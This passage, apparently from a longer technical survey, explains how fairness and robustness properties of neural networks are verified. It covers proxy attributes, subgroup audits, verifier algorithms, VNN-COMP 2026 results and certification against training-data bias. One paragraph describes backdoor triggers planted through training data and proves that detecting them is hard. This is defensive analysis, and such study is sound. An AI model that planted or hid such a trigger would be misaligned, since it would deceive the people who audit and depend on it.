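A developer can make a proof of individual fairness trivial by removing the protected column from the model's inputs. Two applicants who differ only in gender then have identical inputs, so the model must give them the same answer. Boetius and colleagues see this as a reason not to accept individual fairness as a sufficient test of fairness.

The model that rejects part-time workers passes the proof because it has no gender input, yet in the second town it approves 90% of the men and 60% of the women. Part-time work serves as a stand-in for gender. Restoring the gender column would not help a prover find this, because changing "woman" to "man" leaves "part-time" as it was. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues give the example of a postcode in a mostly African-American neighbourhood, from which a model can infer race. A chest X-ray has no race column to delete or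 change, but Gichoya and colleagues found that networks can predict a patient's race from the pixels.

Counterfactual fairness is designed to deal with stand-ins. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) explain in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that it requires the prediction to stay the same when the protected attribute changes in a causally consistent way, so anything that gender influences changes along with gender. If women in the second town work part-time because they do most of the childcare, the altered copy of a female part-time worker might work full-time, and the model would fail this test.

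Writing this property requires a causal model of how gender affects employment, and the bank's records alone cannot confirm that model. The records would be the same whether women were pushed into part-time work or chose it for reasons the bank considers irrelevant. FairNNV also uses the term "counterfactual fairness", but for a simpler test that changes only the sensitive column, so its results of 87% and 89% do not account for stand-ins.

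Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues have a third measure, net preference, that can detect stand-ins without a causal model. It applies one group's acceptance rule to both populations and compares the shares accepted. Any difference must come from the other inputs. In their experiments, shuffling the race column before training did little to reduce net preference, because the stand-ins remained, while adding the extra training examples reduced it greatly. But calculating net preference requires knowing how the other inputs are distributed within each group, so a bank that has deleted gender from its files cannot calculate it for men and women.

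### Fair by race and by gender, but not by both

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) shows how naming the groups in advance can go wrong even when the data contain all the relevant attributes. Suppose a population has equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, and a model approves only black men and white women.

| Approval rate | Men | Women | Both |
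|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model can accept 50% of people in each racial group and 50% of each gender while rejecting every black woman and every white man. Checking race and gender separately would not reveal this bias. In experiments on real data, Kearns and colleagues found that standard training methods can produce similar but less extreme fairness violations.

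Checking every combination of attributes becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, a group can require "yes" for an attribute, require "no", or leave it open, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, groups. A computer that checked a million groups a second would finish in about an hour, but with 40 attributes it would need about 385,000 years. If groups can also depend on weighted sums of numerical attributes, the list of possible groups is infinite.

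Nor can an auditor demand fairness for every conceivable set of people. One such set contains exactly the people whom the model gets wrong, and every imperfect model is unfair to it. Kearns and colleagues therefore fix a class *G* of subgroups that people can define from the protected attributes, such as all the combinations above. They require, for every group *g* in *G*,

*α*(*g*) × *β*(*g*) ≤ *γ*.

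Here *α*(*g*) is the group's share of the population, *β*(*g*) is the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate, and *γ* is now the largest permitted product. Multiplying by *α* keeps tiny groups, whose rates nobody can estimate well, from dominating the audit, but it also gives small groups weak protection. If the overall approval rate is 60% and *γ* is 0.02, a model can reject every member of a group that makes up 3% of applicants and still pass the audit, because 0.03 × 0.6 is 0.018.

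### Why finding an unfair group is as hard as learning

Kearns and colleagues prove that searching *G* for an unfair group is computationally equivalent to a problem in learning theory called weak agnostic learning. A learner receives a class of rules and examples with yes-or-no labels. If some rule in the class has an error of at most 1/2 − *ε*, the learner must, with high probability and in reasonable time, find a rule in the class with an error of at most 1/2 − *ε*′, where *ε*′ may be smaller than *ε*. "Agnostic" means no rule has to fit the examples perfectly, and "weak" means the learner only has to do somewhat better than guessing.

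Treating the model's decisions as labels shows the connection. Suppose the model approves half of all applicants, and a group that makes up a share *α* of applicants has an approval rate of 1/2 + *β*. A rule that predicts "approved" for everyone in the group and "rejected" for everyone else is then right with probability 1/2 + 2*αβ*. For black men in the example, *α* is 1/4 and *β* is 1/2, so the rule is right three times out of four. Any unfairly treated group therefore provides a rule that beats guessing. Conversely, any rule that predicts the model's decisions from protected attributes better than chance picks out an unfairly treated group.

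Because of this equivalence, known hardness results also apply to auditing. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially can audit every population, even when the groups are defined by simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes or by whether a weighted sum of attributes passes a threshold. Kearns and colleagues calculate that the sample needed to estimate the rates for all these groups at once need not be very large, so the difficulty is computation rather than missing data.

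They respond that their theorem concerns the worst case. Machine learning routinely solves problems that are intractable in the worst case, and the equivalence means that any method that learns well on a particular dataset can also audit it. They demonstrated this on data about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes and groups defined by weighted sums. Their algorithm alternated between a learner, which adjusted the model, and an auditor, which used ordinary regression to look for the group with the worst violation. It produced models with approximately equal false-positive rates across the groups and errors low enough for the models to remain useful. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Němeček and colleagues used a similar loop in 2026, adding the most violated subgroup constraint each time until no violations remained.

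This reply is convincing for finding unfairness but less so for proving its absence. When regression finds a group with a low approval rate, anyone can check the rate. When it finds nothing, there may still be an unfair group that it missed, so the audit does not prove fairness. The hard cases may not be unusual. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Hsu and colleagues that auditing remains computationally hard even when the features follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and each group lies on one side of a plane.

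### Audits with gaps in the records

Many organisations do not know the race or gender of everyone they assess, because they never asked or people declined to answer. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested how much this missing data affects an audit that compares several methods for making a model fairer and recommends one. He used four prediction tasks based on US census surveys and hid between 20% and 100% of the race and sex labels from the methods.

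Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. But repeating the audit with all the labels and a different random seed, which also changed the sampled records, changed it in 53.8%. A recommendation that changes when labels are missing may therefore reflect only the audit's normal instability. The experiment does not show that an auditor can manage without labels, because Tomar used the complete labels to measure the results, and a bank with gaps in its records could not do that. When every label was hidden from training, the methods that rely on groups became the same as ordinary training.

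He also looked for the problem that Kearns and colleagues described. In 69.9% of the cases where a method narrowed a gap by race or by sex, it widened a gap between combinations of the two or lowered accuracy for the worst-off combination. Random variation alone produced a rate of 55.0%. Most of the excess came from a method that sets different approval thresholds for different groups to equalise their error rates. It reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both for the population and for the worst-off combination, so it narrowed the gaps largely by making the model worse for everyone. Measuring only the gaps by race and sex would have shown an improvement.

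An outside auditor may have neither the model's weights nor the bank's files. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) describes an auditor who can only send the model inputs and read its answers, and who wants to estimate the largest difference in average outcome between any two groups. The auditor learns a function that compares members of different groups, which is simpler than reconstructing the whole model, and chooses each query to be informative about that comparison. The number of queries depends on how complicated the differences between groups can be. The method still works if the owner falsifies answers, provided that the chance of a false answer stays below one half. It needs a pool of realistic inputs, because a disparity among people who never apply contributes almost nothing to the average. It defines the groups by a recorded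 attribute.

Audits can take months, and the owner may want to replace the model in the meantime. In Ajarra and Basu's work on model updates, the owner states which models it might switch to, and the auditor identifies those with the same difference in approval rates as the current one. They prove that an auditor can identify all of them, to any chosen accuracy, when the list is finite, but not when the family of possible models has unlimited flexibility. An update that keeps the difference the same could still harm different people. If the new model rejected black women where the old one rejected white women, the gap between men and women would not change.

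### What the audit can reach

How much these methods help depends on what people know about the attribute. If the data include it, as they usually do with age, an engineer can prove individual fairness for a small network, prove demographic parity for a stated population, and search combinations of the attribute with others. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required.

If the data do not record the attribute but someone can name it, the bank can still collect or estimate it. Once an employee suspects that seasonal earnings matter, the bank can ask a sample of applicants about them, or write a formula that identifies seasonal workers from their account balances. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues suggest approximating such hidden attributes with regions of the input space, which a prover can treat as groups.

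But an imperfect formula can hide much of the unfairness. Suppose 20% of applicants are seasonal workers, and the model approves 40% of them and 80% of everyone else. Suppose the formula classifies 80% of each group correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to the model's decisions. Only half of the people it labels "seasonal" are seasonal workers, so the approval rate among them is 60%, compared with 78% among the rest. The audit would show a gap of 18 percentage points when the true gap is 40. A proof about the formula's groups would be just as misleading.

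An audit can indirectly reveal bias against seasonal workers even if nobody has thought of seasonal earnings. If these workers are concentrated among young tenants in coastal towns, a search over combinations of age, housing and postcode could find a low approval rate for that group, and someone who looked into it might discover the reason. But if seasonal workers make up 20% of every group that the recorded attributes can define, and the model approves them at the same low rate in every group, the overall approval rate is 72% in each. An auditor could then check all 3.5 billion combinations of 20 attributes and find no difference.

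## Running the proof and what current tools can settle

Once engineers have specified the right property, and the model's inputs contain every attribute that property refers to, the remaining work is computation. Engineers give the network and the property to a program called a verifier, which may run out of time before it can prove or disprove the property.

### Bounding and splitting

Take a network with one input *x* between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons, and the output

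*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

The claim is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. A person may notice that *y* is the absolute value of *x*, so it cannot be more than 1, but a verifier has to prove the 1.5 bound from the neurons.

The simplest method calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron, then uses these bounds to calculate those of the next layer. Here each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the sum seems to lie between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. The upper bound is too loose because it combines the first neuron's value at *x* = 1 with the second neuron's value at *x* = −1.

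The verifier can then split the inputs at *x* = 0. When *x* is between 0 and 1, the second neuron is off and the output lies between 0 and 1. When *x* is between −1 and 0, the first neuron is off and the output again lies between 0 and 1. The output cannot exceed 1.5 in either half, which proves the claim.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. If a neuron's sum *z* ranges from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, then ReLU(*z*) never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

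ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

This gives (*x* + 1)/2 for the first neuron and (1 − *x*)/2 for the second. The *x* cancels when the verifier adds them, leaving an upper bound of exactly 1.

Any line *az* with a slope *a* between 0 and 1 stays on or below ReLU(*z*) and so gives a valid lower bound, but some slopes give tighter bounds than others. With a slope of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the lower bound on *y* is *x*, which can be as low as −1. With equal slopes, the bound is 0, the true minimum. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts these slopes to tighten the bounds.

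Straight lines are not always enough. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build difficult test problems from pairs of neurons such as

ReLU(*s* + 0.5) − ReLU(*s* − 0.5).

This difference is never negative, because the first neuron always receives the larger number. But if *s* ranges from −1 to 1, simple interval bounds show only that the difference is at least −0.5, and the best straight-line bounds show only that it is at least −0.125. Splitting on whether the second neuron is on or off proves that the difference is never negative. If the second neuron is off, the difference equals the first neuron's output, which cannot be negative because it comes from a ReLU. If the second neuron is on, the first is on too, and the difference is exactly 1.

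Researchers call this combination of methods branch and bound. The verifier bounds the output, splits a case whose bounds are too loose, and repeats until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. There can be up to 2ⁿ cases when *n* neurons are undecided. The three hidden neurons in Bollig's network gave eight patterns, but the 300 in an ACAS Xu network could give about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

A verifier rarely has to examine all of them. Fixing one neuron often decides others, as in the pair above, and tight bounds can settle a case while many neurons are still undecided. If the network has only a few inputs, the verifier can divide the input range instead of splitting cases by neuron.

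### Why some networks will defeat any known method

A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete, meaning it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem there. A method that was fast for every network would therefore give a fast way to solve every problem in NP. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, credits the result to Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, and to Sälzer and Lange.

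The proof of hardness turns a logic puzzle into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and the puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. In Wurm's version, the network has one input for each variable. For each clause, it adds up the truth values of the three parts to get *s*, then computes ReLU(*s*) − ReLU(*s* − 1), which is 0 if no part is true and 1 if at least one is. The output is the number of satisfied clauses, and in-between inputs such as 0.7 never score higher than the true-or-false values they round to. For a formula with 100 clauses, proving that the output never reaches 100 therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

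Verification remains hard even for small or simple networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves this for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves it for networks with at most four neurons in each layer. Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption, adding random noise to every weight does not make exact verification easy on average, which suggests that contrived weights are not the only source of difficulty.

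Wurm shows that monotonicity and a form of counterfactual fairness are no harder to check than ordinary verification problems, so existing tools can handle them. A backdoor is a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image, that makes the network give a chosen answer whatever else the input contains. An attacker can plant one through the training data. Detecting a backdoor is harder than finding an ordinary counterexample, which is a single bad input, because a trigger has to work on every input. For triggers built from a finite set of values, Wurm proves that detection is one level above ordinary verification in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that starts with NP. Unless that hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists doubt, a modest number of ordinary robustness checks cannot replace the search for a trigger.

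This matters for unlisted attributes because a backdoor resembles an extreme shortcut. If a metal token made a network diagnose pneumonia in every scan that showed it, the token would be a trigger. Searching through all possible triggers would be harder than checking one, even if a developer could define them all precisely.

Verification also becomes harder when the weights are uncertain, for example because a memory fault might alter them. Each weight multiplies the value it receives, so if both can vary, the verifier has to reason about products of unknowns. Wurm proves that this moves the problem into a class believed to be harder than NP, even for networks without ReLUs.

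A controller that steers a car runs many times, and each output affects its next input. Bournez and colleagues study networks that feed their output back in as input, and ask whether they can ever reach a forbidden state. If the limit on the number of steps is written in unary, with one mark per step, the problem is NP-complete. If the limit is written in binary, where 30 digits can represent a billion steps, the problem is complete for NEXP, a much harder class. Without a limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case, because such a network can simulate any computer program.

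In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above 0, where *n* is the number of variables. It gave computer scientists an even stronger reason for pessimism until OpenAI proved it false in October 2026. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows like *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), which is eventually smaller than any fixed fraction of *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports a simpler one from November.

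Results that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support. For example, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) used it to argue that the known algorithms for checking whether a ReLU network can produce a positive output are close to the best possible. Those algorithms may still be close to the best possible, but this argument no longer proves it.

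The NP-completeness results still stand because they never depended on the hypothesis. The new algorithm also wouldn't help a verifier much in practice. For a million variables, log log *n*/√(log *n*) is about 0.97 with logarithms to base 2, so even with a hidden constant of 1, the exponent would be only 3% smaller than *n*.

### The 2026 competition

These theorems concern the hardest cases, and the networks people train may be easier to verify. The best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, the annual competition between verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools and 16 problem sets in its main track. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 sets, containing 3,373 problems.

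Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and most teams in 2026 chose one with a single graphics processor. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong verdict, and scores zero if it reaches no verdict. The organisers scale the scores so that every set of problems counts equally, whether it has 12 problems or 1,080.

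The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties (59%), refuted 1,182 (35%) and left 208 unresolved (6%). It received one penalty. Almost a third of the problems come from safeNLP, a set of tiny networks that classify sentences. Without that set, the unresolved share rises to 9%.

Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 problems with no penalties. Ladner and colleagues report that its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

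SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds but never splits the problem into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Much of the work on verifiers goes into finding proofs, which is harder.

The winner's results on six of the sets show how much the difficulty varies:

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
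|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentences (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,300 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

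These counts do not estimate how often verification would succeed on a network from industry, because the designers choose the problems and the participants vote on which sets to include. For the CIFAR-100 and transformer sets, the designers also removed images for which a basic method gave a proof.

### Why a large network can be easier than a small one

α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of the problems for transformers about two thousand times smaller. The number of parameters determines how long it takes to calculate the bounds once. How often the verifier has to split depends on how many neurons stay undecided, and therefore on the property and the range of inputs it covers.

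Some of the VGG16 properties let only one pixel change. Most neurons then receive almost the same sum as before, so the verifier can immediately determine whether they are on or off, and much of the network reduces to fixed arithmetic. Other VGG16 properties let all 150,528 input values vary, but the winner could prove those too, presumably because the permitted changes were small.

The type of network also affects how hard the proof is. Transformers, which current language models are built on, use attention, which multiplies numbers that all depend on the input. If a verifier tracks only that two numbers each lie between −1 and 1, it has to allow for a product of −1, even if the numbers are always equal and their product can never be negative. Errors like this build up from layer to layer.

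The models in the transformer set therefore have only two or three layers and few attention heads, and use an easier-to-analyse component in place of a standard one. They classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The properties allow each pixel value to change by just 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

Two other sets support this explanation. One includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and the winner settled all 32 of its problems. In the other, relusplitter, a program has rewritten networks to compute exactly the same function with more undecided neurons, which makes a property harder to settle without changing whether it is true. α,β-CROWN still settled all 120 problems in that set, while the third-placed tool, PyRAT, settled 94.

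Developers can take advantage of this by training networks to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues include results for six image classifiers trained this way, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, or 5%, and those timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing.

A more accurate network can be harder to verify. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, one network classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and the verifier could prove 66.0% both correct and robust to changes of 2/255. A wider version classified 85.4% correctly, but the proved share fell to 60.3%, and the share on which the verifier ran out of time rose from 6.6% to 14.3%.

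### When a proof is wrong

A verifier is a program, so its code can have bugs even when its method is sound. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools received penalties for wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples. α,β-CROWN and one other tool received one penalty each, NeuralSAT received 94, and Agate, an early version of a new tool, received 955. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

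Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A false proof is harder to expose, because someone has to find an input that contradicts it. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The competition had little chance of catching a false proof there, because the designers had already removed every transformer problem for which they could find a counterexample. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but it received ten penalties on other sets.

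Troxell and colleagues deal with this by constructing problems whose answers they know in advance. One method starts the network with layers that compute

*t* + ReLU(*p* − *x*) + ReLU(*x* − *q*),

which equals *t* for every *x* between *p* and *q*. If the property covers only that range, the later layers always receive the same number, so the network's answer cannot change, however large and complicated those layers are. With problems of this general kind, Troxell and colleagues found several numerical problems and a programming error in popular verifiers.

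Computers round numbers, so the order of operations can change a result. In the 32-bit floating-point arithmetic common on graphics processors, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because 100,000,001 cannot be stored exactly. Subtracting first gives 1. Two machines that add numbers in different orders can therefore get slightly different outputs from the same network. Many verifiers assume exact real numbers, so their theorems may fail for the deployed program when an output lies very close to the limit. In the first example of this section, the claim that *y* is at most 1 is true but leaves no margin, so one upward rounding error would appear to refute it.

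Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a counterexample to it, and both could be counted as right. The 2026 rules require the input to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers recalculate the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the condition for a counterexample by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer cannot count against a tool that reports a proof.

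This compromise still permits contradictions. In a set of 50 cruise-control problems outside the main track, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples. These add up to 51, so the two tools must have received credit for opposite verdicts on at least one problem.

A verifier can account for rounding, and PyRAT does so when it runs on an ordinary processor. But it is harder in theory to verify exactly the arithmetic that a machine performs. Wurm cites a proof by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that the problem is PSPACE-complete for networks with finite-precision numbers when the specification can refer to individual bits. PSPACE contains all of NP and is probably larger.

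For important uses, engineers can add a safety margin to the property and run two independently written verifiers. A stronger safeguard is a verifier that writes out its proof so that a much simpler program can check each step. Some tools already do this, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring it of every competitor as a long-term goal.

### The distance to language models

Kimi K2, an open language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the competition's vision transformers. The comparison with the transformers is more informative because they use attention, as language models do. Language models also have dozens of layers, while those transformers have two or three. And a language model runs again for each new piece of text it generates, so a proof about a whole answer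 must cover many passes through the network.

The competition's own language problems avoid this difficulty. In safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the result. The verifier examines only that small network. For each sentence, the designers generated reworded versions and took the smallest box containing their numbers. The property requires the network to give the same answer everywhere in the box. The winner refuted 61% of these properties, but a counterexample in such a box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

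Verifiers will probably keep improving. When researchers first verified ACAS Xu, each problem took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each, and the winner took about two seconds on many of them. Similar progress on transformers would let verifiers handle more useful models.

Faster verifiers would not improve the properties people give them to check. They could settle the nine open problems about traffic signs, but the results would still cover only small changes to a few photographs of German signs.

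## Proving that suspected data bias would not change a prediction

The proofs described so far concern one finished model. Suppose the bank learns that some clerks entered late payments as defaults. With correct records, training would have produced a different model, and some applicants might have received a different answer. The bank cannot correct the records and retrain, because nobody knows which entries are wrong.

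Checking the finished model can reveal signs of bias in its data. *FANNet* (Naseer, Minhas and colleagues, 2019) analysed a small network that distinguishes two types of leukaemia using five genes. For the test patients it classified correctly, the network's answer stayed correct when the inputs changed by any whole percentage up to 11%. Larger changes caused more errors for patients with the type that made up only about 30% of the training data. But this kind of analysis cannot determine how a network trained on balanced data would have classified those patients, which requires a proof that also covers the training.

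### Stating how the data might be wrong

Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, start with a bias model, a formal statement of how the training data might be wrong. Given a training set *T*, the bias model *B* defines a set *B*(*T*) of alternative training sets. It includes *T* itself and is meant to include the data that would exist without the bias, but nobody has to know which member that is. A prediction for a case *x* is pointwise robust if

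there is a label *i* such that, for every *T*′ in *B*(*T*), *h*_T′(*x*) = *i*.

Here *h*_T′ is the model that the training procedure produces from *T*′.

The basic bias models allow for missing records, wrong labels or fake records. Suppose 70 of 100 past customers in some category repaid their loans, and up to ten records have one of these faults:

| Possible fault | Alternative training sets | Possible share who repaid |
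|---|---|---|
| Missing records | Up to 10 records added | 70/110 to 80/110 (0.64 to 0.73) |
| Wrong labels | Up to 10 labels changed | 60/100 to 80/100 (0.60 to 0.80) |
| Fake records | Up to 10 records removed | 60/90 to 70/90 (0.67 to 0.78) |

Wrong labels give the widest range, because each correction moves a customer from one side of the count to the other. Users can combine these faults and restrict each to a group. For example, the bank could state that up to ten of the "default" labels at one branch are wrong and that up to 20 records of young applicants are missing.

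### A hiring decision

In an example from Meyer and colleagues, an employer has the test scores of nine past applicants. It rejected all four who scored 3 or less and accepted four of the five who scored more. The training procedure builds a decision tree with a single split at 3, the threshold that best separates accepted from rejected applicants. The tree accepts anyone who scores above 3, because more than half of the past applicants in that group (a share of 0.8) were accepted.

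Now suppose the employer may have wrongly rejected one Black applicant. It rejected two Black applicants, with scores of 1 and 8, so *B*(*T*) contains three training sets, which are the original and two versions with one of those labels changed. The best threshold is 3 in all of them. The accepted share above it is either 4/5 or 5/5, which gives the interval [0.8, 1]. The model is therefore certain to accept a new applicant with a score of 7, whether or not one of the old rejections was wrongful. If any two of the nine labels could be wrong, the share above the threshold could fall to 2/5, and this proof would fail.

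With three possible training sets, one could train a decision tree on each and compare their predictions. But if up to ten labels among 1,000 records may be wrong, there are more than 10²³ possible training sets, and a computer that trained a million trees a second would need over eight billion years to cover them all. If records may be missing and an input can take any real value, the number of possible training sets is infinite.

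The researchers' program, Antidote-P, avoids this by running the training procedure once, with intervals in place of numbers. For each possible threshold, it calculates the lowest and highest values the measure of separation could take over all the training sets. It keeps every threshold that might be the best for at least one of those sets, then finds the answers the new applicant could receive from the resulting trees. If only one answer is possible, Antidote-P certifies the prediction.

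The method is sound but incomplete. Its intervals can combine the best case for one quantity with the worst case for another, even if no single training set produces both. The method can therefore fail to certify a prediction that bias could not change.

### Results for decision trees

Meyer and colleagues tested Antidote-P on three datasets about people. Adult Income contains census records, Drug Consumption concerns drug use, and COMPAS contains records of US defendants for predicting whether they will reoffend. The table gives the percentage of test predictions that the program certified when any of the training labels could be wrong, up to the stated share.

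| Labels that may be wrong | Drug Consumption | Adult Income | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 94.5 | 95.8 | 81.9 |
| 0.1% | 94.5 | 72.9 | 71.5 |
| 0.2% | 94.5 | 70.2 | 47.8 |
| 0.4% | 92.1 | 34.8 | 20.6 |
| 0.7% | 85.1 | Out of memory | 3.0 |
| 1.0% | 7.1 | Out of memory | 3.0 |

COMPAS has 4,629 training records, so 0.05% is two labels and 1% is 46. The researchers attribute its low certification rates to how poorly the best split separates the two outcomes. When a branch contains nearly equal numbers of each, a few corrected labels can reverse the majority. Missing records reduced certification less than wrong labels did. With 0.4% of records missing, the program certified 45.3% of COMPAS predictions.

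These trees have only one or two levels of splits. With more levels, the program certifies fewer predictions because it must allow for all the wrong labels falling into the same small branch. When 0.2% of labels could be wrong, the certified share for Drug Consumption fell from 94.5% with one level to 55.9% with two and 4.5% with three. Computation also grows quickly with the share of labels that could be wrong. One Adult Income prediction took 0.6 seconds at 0.1%, but 5,200 seconds and 60 gigabytes of memory at 0.6%.

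To find out how many uncertified predictions could change, Meyer and colleagues took 100 COMPAS cases and retrained the tree on 10,000 randomly altered training sets. With up to 1% of labels wrong, they found a training set that changed the prediction for 15 of the cases. The program certifies only about 3% of predictions at that level, so for roughly four in five predictions it remains unknown whether this much bias could change the result.

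### Whose records are suspect

When 0.4% of the COMPAS labels could be wrong, the program certified 50.4% of predictions for White women, 38.8% for White men and none for Black people. The best split separated the outcomes of White women more cleanly than those of Black people. Random retraining with 3% of labels open to change altered the predictions for half of the Black women and 37% of the Black men tested, compared with 29% of the White women and 27% of the White men. Meyer and colleagues conclude that predictions about Black people from trees trained on COMPAS are more likely to be vulnerable to data bias.

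Those figures assume that anyone's label could be wrong. A social scientist might instead suspect that heavier policing led the authorities to record some Black people as reoffending who otherwise would not have been recorded that way. With this bias model, the program certified about half of the predictions in every group at a bias level of 0.4%. But at levels from 1.1% to 10.8%, the highest reported, it certified 32.9% of predictions for White people and none for Black people.

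The same inequality could also mean that some White people who should have had a conviction have a clean record because of lighter policing. When the researchers allowed only those labels to change, the gap between groups almost disappeared, and Black men had the highest certified share. The researchers do not know how much of these differences comes from the data and how much comes from loose intervals.

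The COMPAS records do not show which description is right. Someone has to decide what the records would have looked like under fair policing, and that decision can determine which group's predictions appear reliable.

### Exact answers for linear regression

For one common type of model, the effect of wrong labels can be calculated exactly. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*, use the fact that a prediction from least-squares regression is a weighted sum of the training labels:

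*ŷ* = *z*₁*y*₁ + … + *z*ₙ*y*ₙ, where *z* = *x*ᵀ(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ.

The matrix *X* contains the inputs of the training cases, *y* their labels, and *x* the inputs of the new case. The weights *z* do not depend on the labels, so correcting a label changes only one term of the sum.

Suppose a company predicts a new employee's salary from three current ones, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If one of the three salaries may be $10,000 too low, correcting it could raise the prediction by at most $5,000, or $8,000 if two may be too low. With thousands of records, the program multiplies each weight by the largest permitted change, sorts the results, and adds up the largest ones. This either proves that a prediction stays within a chosen distance of the original or produces a set of corrected labels that moves it further.

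If up to 1% of labels could be wrong, this method certified 72.8% of regression predictions on COMPAS, and Antidote-P certified 3.0% of decision-tree predictions. The figures are not directly comparable because the regression figure is exact, while the tree figure omits robust predictions that Antidote-P could not certify.

Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, applied the exact method to US mortgage applications, where the model predicts whether the lender approved the loan. When 0.1% of labels could change, 93.9% of predictions were certain to stay the same. That share fell to 61.3% at 1%, 16.2% at 3% and 0.4% at 5%. They suggest that a lender could send applicants whose predictions could change to a person or a second model, or give them the most favourable answer in their range. A bank that chose the last option would soon reach its lending limit.

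The researchers also show that the result depends on how a suspicion is worded. A pay gap could mean that women earn up to $10,000 too little or that men earn up to $10,000 too much, and these define different sets of alternative data. The researchers tested a similar choice on Wisconsin census data, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. When up to 12% of all labels could be wrong, no prediction was certain. Over 95% of predictions were certain when only Black people's labels could change, and only from the lower income class to the higher, compared with over 60% when only White people's labels could change, and only from higher to lower.

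The 95% is less reassuring than it looks because Black people make up only about 2% of the Wisconsin records, so this bias model lets few labels change. In the 2022 work, a similar restriction greatly raised the certified share for White people in Wisconsin but hardly changed it for Black people, whose predictions were the ones in doubt. In Georgia, where the data contain many more Black people, the restriction raised the share for both groups.

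### Following a neural network through its training

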